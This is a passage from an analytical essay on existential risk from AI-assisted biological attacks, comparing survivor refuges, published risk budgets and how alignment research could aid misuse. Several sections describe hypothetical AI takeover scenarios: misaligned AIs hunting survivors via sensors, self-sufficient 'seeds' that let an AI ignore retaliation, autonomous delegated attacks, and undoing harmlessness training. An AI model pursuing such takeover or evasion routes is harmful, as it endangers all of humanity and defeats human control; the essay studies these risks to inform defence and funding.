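*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. Organisations with old computer systems and little money are the worst placed, because they face stronger attackers but can't use AI themselves. If attackers get a new AI capability three months after defenders do, and a hospital takes a year to install a defence against it, the hospital will be exposed for nine months. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries, and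 warns that those without leading AI companies could lose access to the best models if a foreign government or company cut them off.

### Attack and defence in biology

Defenders with more and better AI could still lose if attacking is much easier than defending. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange calls biology "offence-dominant" because causing harm takes much less effort than preventing it. He cites a RAND paper on five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers. One of them is how quickly a disease spreads.

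The exception is resources. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the RAND work, points out that governments, universities and drug companies have more money and equipment than attackers, and don't have to work in secret. This advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI takes over more of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study in which attackers are already ahead and AI may widen their lead.

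AI could also help defenders at every stage of an outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI that detects unusual patterns of illness across human, animal and plant health records, speeds up the design of medicines, and helps investigators work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. If they found that it was deliberate, police would know to look for the attackers before they could strike again.

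EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* lists three technologies that might eventually put defenders ahead. Genetic monitoring can detect a new disease before anyone knows what to look for. Vaccine designers can start work within days of reading a germ's genetic code. And far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can inactivate more than 95% of airborne germs in a room without harming the people in it. The danger is greatest in the years before enough of these defenses are in place.

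AI will probably speed up the parts of vaccine development that are already fast. During COVID-19, scientists designed a vaccine within days, then spent most of a year testing it and making enough doses. CEPI, an organisation that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the best closed ones. If someone had used a closed model to discover a new biological danger on the day of its release, a vaccine that met CEPI's target would have arrived more than a month after the open model.

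Defences that work against any airborne disease avoid this race, because people can install them before an attack. They don't have to be perfect either. If each infected person would normally infect R others, an outbreak shrinks once defences prevent more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. For a disease with an R of 5, that is 80%. Together, masks, clean air and ultraviolet light could prevent many infections, although they protect only people who have and use them. Early detection gives people more time to start using them. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, wants the country to be able to detect as many kinds of biological threat as possible, and to do so early.

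Moulange is probably right that, for the foreseeable future, starting a catastrophic outbreak will be easier than stopping one. Causing extinction is harder, because the attack has to reach almost every group of people, much as a cyber defender has to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. Humanity survives if a few thousand people hold out somewhere, and good protective equipment and stored food for one person in 10,000 would cover 800,000. In biology, defenders could therefore have the advantage in preventing extinction even if attackers have the advantage in causing mass death.

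### What would still work after a collapse

After a successful first strike, the defenders' 10 million AI copies would help only if the machines running them stayed on. If nearly everyone died, the data centres would soon shut down for lack of power and repairs. Survivors could then no longer use a closed model that ran on a company's servers, and neither could the attackers unless they had stolen a copy.

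Some AI would outlast the companies that made it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A phone uses a few watts, so a small solar panel could keep it charged. A computer running a larger model might need several hundred watts, which a household's solar panels could supply on a sunny day.

The best models would be much harder to run. Shulman gave the example of an 80-terabyte model. The leading chips of the time had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take 500 to 1,000 of them just to hold the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is smaller, but at around 3 trillion parameters it is still far too big for a laptop. Survivors could keep a copy of a large model on cheap hard disks and still have no way to run it. They would have to rely on small models, which might be up to a year behind the best AI from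 before the collapse.

Survivors could still use a small model to learn how to treat an infection, repair a water pump or save seed for the next year. It would be most useful against the failed harvests and bad luck that Rodriguez's scattered groups would face anyway. It would do little against armed people or machines, except perhaps help survivors plan how to hide.

Releasing open-weight models gives attackers tools that nobody can withdraw. Because they can't be withdrawn, these models might also be the only AI that ordinary survivors had after a collapse. A country that kept its people dependent on a few companies' servers might therefore be safer from a first attack but worse off if one happened.

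Communications would fail sooner than small computers. Mobile phone masts need electricity, and their backup batteries usually last only hours. Satellites would stay in orbit, but people on the ground have to operate them. Survivors with radios could warn other groups, though transmitting might reveal their position to a pursuer with the right equipment. Only listening would be safer, but some groups would have to transmit for warnings to spread.

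Human attackers would have many of the same problems, but they would have known what was coming and could have stored fuel, spare computers and a large AI model in advance. Governments have also stocked bunkers, however, so the attackers would not necessarily be the best-equipped people left. A small group might face an equal opponent in a surviving army base.

Shulman's AIs might be able to avoid such a contest. He describes a "seed", a small set of flexible machines that could make more parts than it lost to wear and gradually rebuild an industrial economy. An AI with a few seeds in remote places could use every weapon it had on the rest of the world, because it would no longer need the old economy. Retaliation might not deter it, since it might not care about losing copies of itself as long as some survived. A seed would require technology far beyond today's, and Shulman calls it "a very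 extreme technological demand". Human attackers could use one too, but as long as they wanted to live, they would also need a safe place, which their enemies could try to destroy.

### Bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples

Murphy (2021), in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, argues that even an extremely deadly engineered pandemic would leave at least a few hundred or thousand people alive. The essay draws on a paper by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about refuges where people could survive a global disaster. Beckstead concluded that building new refuges was mostly a poor investment because the world already had many government bunkers, private shelters and submarines (whose crews are the "sardines" of Murphy's title), as well as 100 to 200 uncontacted peoples. Murphy expects that the survivors could rebuild civilisation over many generations. He writes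 that a hostile superintelligence is different because it "could probably hunt everyone down".

A commenter called AllAmericanBreakfast, a biomedical engineering student, replied that human attackers might do this too. They would know what their attack was likely to do, so they could prepare a bunker for themselves and plan how to find the other survivors and kill or rule them with ordinary weapons. The commenter suggested that anyone with the resources and organisation for the first attack might also be able to carry out this second step, but saw an advantage in attackers having to act twice, because it gives other people a second opportunity to stop them.

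The student is right that plans for a biological attack needn't end with the disease, but a group that could start a pandemic wouldn't necessarily be able to kill the survivors. An infectious disease reproduces and travels with its victims, so the attackers don't have to do most of the work of spreading it. To go after survivors, though, they would have to supply the boats, fuel and soldiers themselves. The student's argument is much more convincing for a government, or for an AI with its own factories, than for three people with a laboratory.

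An attacker who did have vehicles and weapons would find some refuges much easier to defeat than a disease would:

| Refuge | Against a spreading disease | Against an attacker who searches |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker | Strong, if people seal it in time and have enough food | Weak if anyone has a record of where it is, because it can't move |
| Submarine at sea | Strong until the food runs out | Strong until the crew has to land, unless new sensors can find it |
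| Uncontacted people | Strong as long as outsiders stay away | Weak, because they have no modern weapons and don't know that anyone is looking for them |
| Remote island | Strong, if the islanders can keep ships and aircraft away | Weak, because it is on the map |

Isolation protects people from a disease because an infection can't reach them without a carrier. It protects them less from an attacker, who can find a remote island on a map and sail there. Uncontacted peoples are the clearest example. They could live through a pandemic without ever hearing of it, and they already grow, gather or hunt their own food. But governments know roughly where many of them live, and someone who wanted to kill them would meet little resistance.

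Submarines are the best of these refuges against both threats. A nuclear-powered submarine makes its own electricity, air and fresh water, so its crew can stay hidden until the food runs out, usually after a few months. Most crews are mostly men, so they would have to join other survivors to have enough children. Some submarines carry nuclear missiles, so their crews could also fight back if they could work out whom to attack.

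Shulman thinks AI could weaken even this protection by making better use of existing sensor data to find hidden submarines. When Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had held out against armies with far better technology, Shulman answered that legal and ethical limits had restrained the stronger armies. He expects an AI in control of a territory to watch people through their phones and to use satellites and other sensors to find anyone without one. The AI would already need military control and a working network, and a human attacker might have destroyed the network in the first strike.

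Beckstead's advice looks different if an attacker is searching for survivors. Existing bunkers are least useful against a government, because governments built many of them and builders and suppliers keep records of the rest. A few new refuges in secret places might add more protection than many more known ones. Keeping them secret would be difficult, since people have to dig and stock them and choose who goes inside. An AI that could read those people's messages might find out about the refuges before they were finished.

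## What the answer does to published risk budgets

Secret refuges compete for money with vaccines, detection and AI safety research. One guide to dividing the money is a risk budget, which splits the total chance of an existential catastrophe among its causes. The best known is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the total at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. Ord estimates the chance at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He doesn't list people who use AI to kill as a separate cause.

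They might belong in the AI line. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a forum user called MichaelA lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that it could cover:

1. AIs that aren't trying to do what their operators want.
2. AIs that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes.
3. AIs that do what their operators want, when the operators are malicious or hungry for power.
4. AIs that follow the values people think they have, when those values are wrong.
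5. AIs with no aims of their own that destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

Ord's discussion is mostly about the first kind. He mentions deliberate misuse as another threat, but doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes it. MichaelA finds it hard to believe that Ord left it out as negligible, since Ord's table includes a risk as small as one in a billion. MichaelA tentatively suspects that none of the first four kinds is more important than the other three combined. If that's right, and Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first, the four together come to at least 2 in 10.

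Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, count malicious use as one of four main sources of catastrophic AI risk, so they would put human attackers who use AI under AI risk. In Ord's budget, a group that used AI to design a disease might come under engineered pandemics instead. A ruler who used an automated army to set up a permanent tyranny might come under "other" human-made risks, a category that includes dystopias and to which Ord gives a 1 in 50 chance.

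### Why AI ranks above nuclear war

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risks of catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead) and extinction separately, so their answers give a rough idea of how much the survivor asymmetry affects the ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list the superforecasters' median estimates alongside Ord's. The last column here divides the superforecasters' extinction figure by their catastrophe figure.

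| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction only because they expected fewer people to survive an AI catastrophe than a nuclear one. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. If they had given both kinds of catastrophe the same chance of ending in extinction, their extinction figure for AI would have been about 0.04%, roughly half the nuclear figure.

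Some teams doubted that an AI would bother with the last survivors. One compared remote tribes to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat. Another thought that even an AI obsessed with making paperclips wouldn't search every jungle village. These are good objections to the idea that an indifferent AI would hunt people down, but they don't apply to an omnicidal human, who wants the villagers dead whether or not they are a threat.

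The tournament had no question about people who use AI to attack. If a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen had the same 18% chance of ending in extinction as one caused by AI, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens would rise from 0.01% to 0.14%, about twice their figure for nuclear weapons. But a small group that used AI only to plan and design its attack would struggle to reach the survivors, so 18% is much too high for most such attacks.

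### Forecasts of AI-assisted outbreaks

Estimates of the biological risk differed widely before AI could help much with biology. The Forecasting Research Institute and Bridget Williams compare six estimates, published between 2008 and the tournament, that range from 0.01% to 3.3%. Part of the spread arises because some estimates cover only extinction and others cover any existential catastrophe. The tournament's biology experts gave about 1%, but only seven of them answered the final survey.

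Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters how AI would affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

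The experts also thought that safeguards could work. If AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a difficult piece of virology, they put the risk at 1.25%. They lowered that to 0.4% if AI companies stopped people from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase. But the experts assumed that the most advanced models would stay closed, and the best open model is now only about three months behind.

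The Forecasting Research Institute's survey about the 2025 laboratory trial of novices also asked how likely a similar outbreak was, whether accidental or deliberate. Respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. It would be 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill one person in 80,000, so these forecasts are evidence about how AI affects the chance that an attack starts, but almost no evidence about the chance that it would go on to kill everyone. If AI also made an extinction-level attack five times as likely, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, and the experts' from 1% to 5%. The two starting estimates differ by a factor of 100, so the choice between them matters far more than a fivefold increase from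 AI.

More recent budgets still put the risk from AI well above the risk from biology. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra (2025) estimates existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. The biological figure is close to the 1.0–3.3% that Thorstad found among leading effective altruists and considers a bit too high.

*The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* gives a much lower estimate, less than 0.01% over the next century for all known threats other than AI, on the grounds that someone in a bunker would survive and could eventually repopulate the planet. Commenters replied that one woman with a store of sperm wouldn't be enough, and that the author was too quick to dismiss threats nobody had thought of. The author makes an exception for an agent that actively seeks out every human. A person who uses AI to do this is such an agent, but it isn't obvious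 whether that person counts as an AI threat or a non-AI one.

### Counting an attack twice, or not at all

An attack that fits two lines of a budget can end up in both or in neither.

| Attack | Lines it could fit | How a budget could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group uses AI to design a disease | Engineered pandemics, or AI | The AI line covers only misalignment, and the pandemic line assumes attackers without AI |
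| A misaligned AI releases a disease | AI, or engineered pandemics | The AI line assumes other methods, and the pandemic line covers only human attackers |
| A human delegates an attack to an AI | AI, or engineered pandemics if it starts with a disease | The AI line covers only disobedient AIs, and the pandemic line stops at the first strike |
| A ruler uses an automated army | AI, war or dystopia | The AI line leaves out misuse, and the others assume that armies need soldiers |

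Suppose the risk is 5% from misaligned AI, 1% from pandemics without AI, and 2% from people who use AI to cause pandemics, for a total of 8%. If the forecaster of AI risk and the forecaster of pandemic risk both include the shared 2%, their estimates add up to 10%. If each leaves it out, expecting the other to count it, their estimates add up to 6%. The 10% total is two-thirds higher than the 6% total, even though neither forecaster has misjudged any of the risks.

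The tournament provides some evidence of omission. Its biology experts were far more worried than the superforecasters about engineered pathogens overall, but the two groups gave similar answers about particular causes, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by states or other groups. The Forecasting Research Institute and Williams suggest that the experts may have been thinking of causes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI that deliberately released a pathogen.

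The superforecasters' extinction figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 0.47%. Asked about extinction from any cause, they gave a median of 1%, which leaves more than half of the total unaccounted for. Medians don't have to add up, so the gap doesn't prove that the list was incomplete, but it is large enough to include attacks that fit none of the questions.

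Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus have the opposite problem. One series of questions asks what the cause would be if a global catastrophe happened. *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk right* adds up the answers and gets 132%. The extra 32 percentage points might come from catastrophes with two causes, such as a pandemic started with AI, or from different people answering each question.

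### Whether biology is half of AI risk

The same author tried to estimate how much of AI risk was really biological risk. Biology had a 27% share, and the author guessed that AI would also be a cause in about half of those cases. Almost half of AI risk would then be biological, which seemed suspiciously high. The author wanted a better estimate because AI safety grantmakers might also want to fund biosecurity if the overlap was large.

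Some people think the overlap is nearly total, because biology is the only method that would give an AI a decent chance of killing everyone soon. A commenter on the post thought the overlap was far less than half. The commenter argued that in the near term, making a disease much worse than natural ones is harder than people assume, and AI that helps attackers also helps defenders. Later, in the commenter's view, a misaligned superintelligence would have so many ways to kill people that blocking one would hardly matter.

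The commenter's last point shows that "half" could mean either the share of AI catastrophes that use biology or the share that biological defences would prevent. Suppose AI risk is 10% and half of it involves a disease. If perfect biological defences made the AI switch to another method that worked 80% of the time, they would reduce the total risk by only one percentage point. The same defences would remove almost all the risk from a small group with no other way to kill billions of people. The useful number for deciding what to fund is how much risk biological defences would remove, which is probably well below half of the risk from a misaligned superintelligence and close to all of the risk from small groups.

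### A worked budget

Suppose there is a 3% chance this century that people using AI kill most of humanity. If the completion probability is 2%, the extinction risk is 0.06%. If it is 50%, the risk is 1.5%, or 25 times as high. The 2% figure is close to the superforecasters' ratio for nuclear weapons, and 50% is about what Greenblatt's estimates imply for AIs that want people dead.

The true figure for human attackers would be an average over different kinds of attack. Suppose attackers hand one attack in twenty to an autonomous AI that can continue without them, and only these attacks have the higher completion probability.

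| | Chance of mass death | Completion probability | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated attacks | 0.15% | 50% | 0.075% |
| All other attacks | 2.85% | 2% | 0.057% |
| Total | 3% | 4.4% | 0.132% |

Delegated attacks make up 5% of the attacks but 57% of the extinction risk. They would still account for half of the risk if only one attack in 26 were delegated. A forecaster who based the completion probability on a typical attack would estimate it at 0.06% and miss more than half of the risk.

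How much an extra 0.075 percentage points matters depends on the rest of the budget. It would make no practical difference to Ord's 10% for AI. But it is about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38%, so people who think misaligned AI is unlikely to kill everyone have more reason to worry about delegated attacks.

### Where the money would go

Suppose each attack in the example kills 5 billion people in the first strike, and the remaining 3 billion die if it leads to extinction. Delegated attacks would then cause about 10 million expected deaths, and other attacks about 144 million. Preventing a tenth of the delegated attacks would reduce extinction risk about 1.3 times as much as preventing a tenth of the others, but it would save only about one-fifteenth as many people alive today. On these numbers, only a funder who cared far more about future generations than about living people would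 give priority to delegated attacks.

Once the AI in a delegated attack is acting on its own, people can stop it in much the same ways as a misaligned AI. A funder who already pays for ways to catch misaligned AIs therefore gets some protection against delegated attacks at no extra cost. Most other attacks need different defences, such as DNA screening and clean air.

The size of a risk also doesn't determine where the next dollar should go. Cotra considers AI risk much larger than biological risk, but suggested in the same post that some generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity. Biosecurity was more neglected, and straightforward work could greatly reduce the risk. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, AI risk is 12.5 times as large as biological risk. An extra person would therefore do more good in biosecurity if the share of biological risk they could remove was more than 12.5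 times the share of AI risk they could remove.

The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, AI received the largest share in every case except the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was more underfunded.

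### When alignment helps the attacker

Money for alignment research could make delegated attacks easier. Attackers can delegate only to an AI that reliably does what they want, and alignment researchers are trying to build AIs that do what people want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. It argues that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard if the AI were not aligned at all, because nobody could get it to follow a plan.

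They don't think alignment has to increase misuse. An AI that was aligned with everybody's interests, instead of its user's, wouldn't help one person harm the rest. But people can use many of the same techniques to align an AI with whatever they like, and some techniques are riskier than others:

- Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also makes it more useful to a malicious user. Companies train models to be harmless too, but a small amount of further training can cheaply undo this.
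- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. It can also do the reverse. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so it is mainly available to developers, thieves and people with open-weight models.
- Corrigibility means that an AI lets people correct it. Whoever gains control of a corrigible AI can also give it a new purpose.
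- Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when people give it unusual or hostile inputs. This could make misuse harder, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct way for it to make misuse easier.

They also distinguish between static alignment, in which an AI shares its user's current goals, and dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change whenever the user's do. They expect static alignment to be less useful for misuse, because the two sets of goals may soon diverge and the user would lose control. This is less reassuring for a delegated attack, because an attacker who expects to die with everyone else won't have any new wishes for the AI to follow, and might prefer an AI whose goal never changed.

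Alignment research would have to greatly increase the risk from human attackers before it did more harm than good. Suppose misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, human attackers have the 0.13% chance from the worked budget, and better alignment halves the risk from misaligned AI. The risk from human attackers would have to become about 20 times as large to cancel the benefit. If the risk from misaligned AI is only 0.38%, the risk from human attackers would have to become about 2.4 times as large, which is much easier to imagine. People with low estimates of misalignment risk therefore have more reason to ask which kind of alignment research they are funding.

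Social measures may avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between AI developers, requiring outside experts to assess models before release, making companies liable for harm, and requiring them to check who their customers are. There is no clear reason to expect that using such measures to reduce one danger would increase the other. Open weights are harder to judge because they give more people the chance to misuse a model, but also help independent safety researchers and stop a few companies from having all the power.

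### The danger of going faster or slower

AI will probably speed up biology long before it can make the world safe from biological threats. This is a problem for people who want to build superintelligence quickly to protect humanity from other dangers, above all engineered pandemics. A model that refuses to help with weapons doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary scientific progress also brings an extinction-level disease closer. If AI fits a century of research into ten years, governments will have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new danger. If people are still free to do their own research, even a well-behaved superintelligence may not be able to remove the danger completely without taking control of the world.

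On this view, the dangerous period lasts from when AI starts to speed up biology until AI controls everything. A shorter period leaves less time for a biological attack but also less time to solve alignment, so moving faster lowers AI-enhanced biological risk and raises takeover risk. A budget that gives each risk a single number can't show that both depend on how fast AI develops.

Suppose the period lasts either 2 years, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, or 20 years, with a 10% chance. If there is a 0.2% chance each year of a biological attack that kills most people, the total chance of such an attack is 0.4% over 2 years and 3.9% over 20. Going faster would then reduce extinction risk from biology by 0.07 percentage points if the completion probability is 2%, and by about 1.8 points if it is 50%. But the extra 20 points of takeover risk would add about 5 points of extinction risk, using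 Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction. On these numbers, rushing to prevent pandemics would increase the overall risk of extinction.

The timing argument probably exaggerates how much control would be necessary. Clean air, early detection and protective equipment could make extinction much less likely without an AI running the world. A deadly enough disease is impossible until someone knows how to make it, but after that the danger depends on defences. If they improve during a slower transition, the biological risk might not keep accumulating at the same rate for 20 years.

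### Numbers too uncertain to use

These calculations could be a waste of time if the estimates behind them are worthless. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of AI existential risk are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that data on deaths from today's AI couldn't settle the matter, because people are worried about future systems and we don't know how society will respond to them.

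Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussions between specialists and superforecasters over four months barely changed either group's minds, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, people concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, whereas the two completion probabilities in the worked budget differ by a factor of 25.

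Track records don't show who is right either. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first 38 tournament questions with known answers and found no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on existential risk. Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

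By the superforecasters' own reasoning, this mistake is a reason to raise their estimate of AI risk. In the tournament, those who answered a follow-up survey had given a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AI able to replace human workers cheaply had arrived by 2070, their median was 1%.

Even the order of the risks is uncertain. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks the errors could be much larger. If Ord's figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for engineered pandemics three times too low, the true risks would be about 3% for AI and 10% for pandemics. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the most optimistic forecasts in the tournament. Near the bottom of the range, excluding forecasts of zero, the forecast annual extinction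 risk from nuclear weapons is about seven times that from AI.

Forecasters also tend to overestimate whichever risk they rank highest. Suppose ten threats each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and forecasters' estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate would usually be about 30 times too high, because it had the largest upward error. AI might be at the top of most budgets partly for this reason.

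These are strong objections to dividing money in exact proportion to Ord's numbers, but weaker objections to using estimates at all, because a government that ignores estimates still has to decide how much to spend on each threat. Governments can favour measures that look worthwhile under very different risk budgets. DNA screening, for example, is useful whether the main danger is a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI that needs someone to make a disease for it.

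Forecasters could also reduce some of the confusion by asking about misaligned AI, human attackers with AI and human attackers without it as three separate causes in future tournaments. For each cause, they could ask how likely extinction would be if half of humanity had already died. No tournament has estimated how many AI-assisted attacks would be delegated, though this has a large effect on the worked budget.
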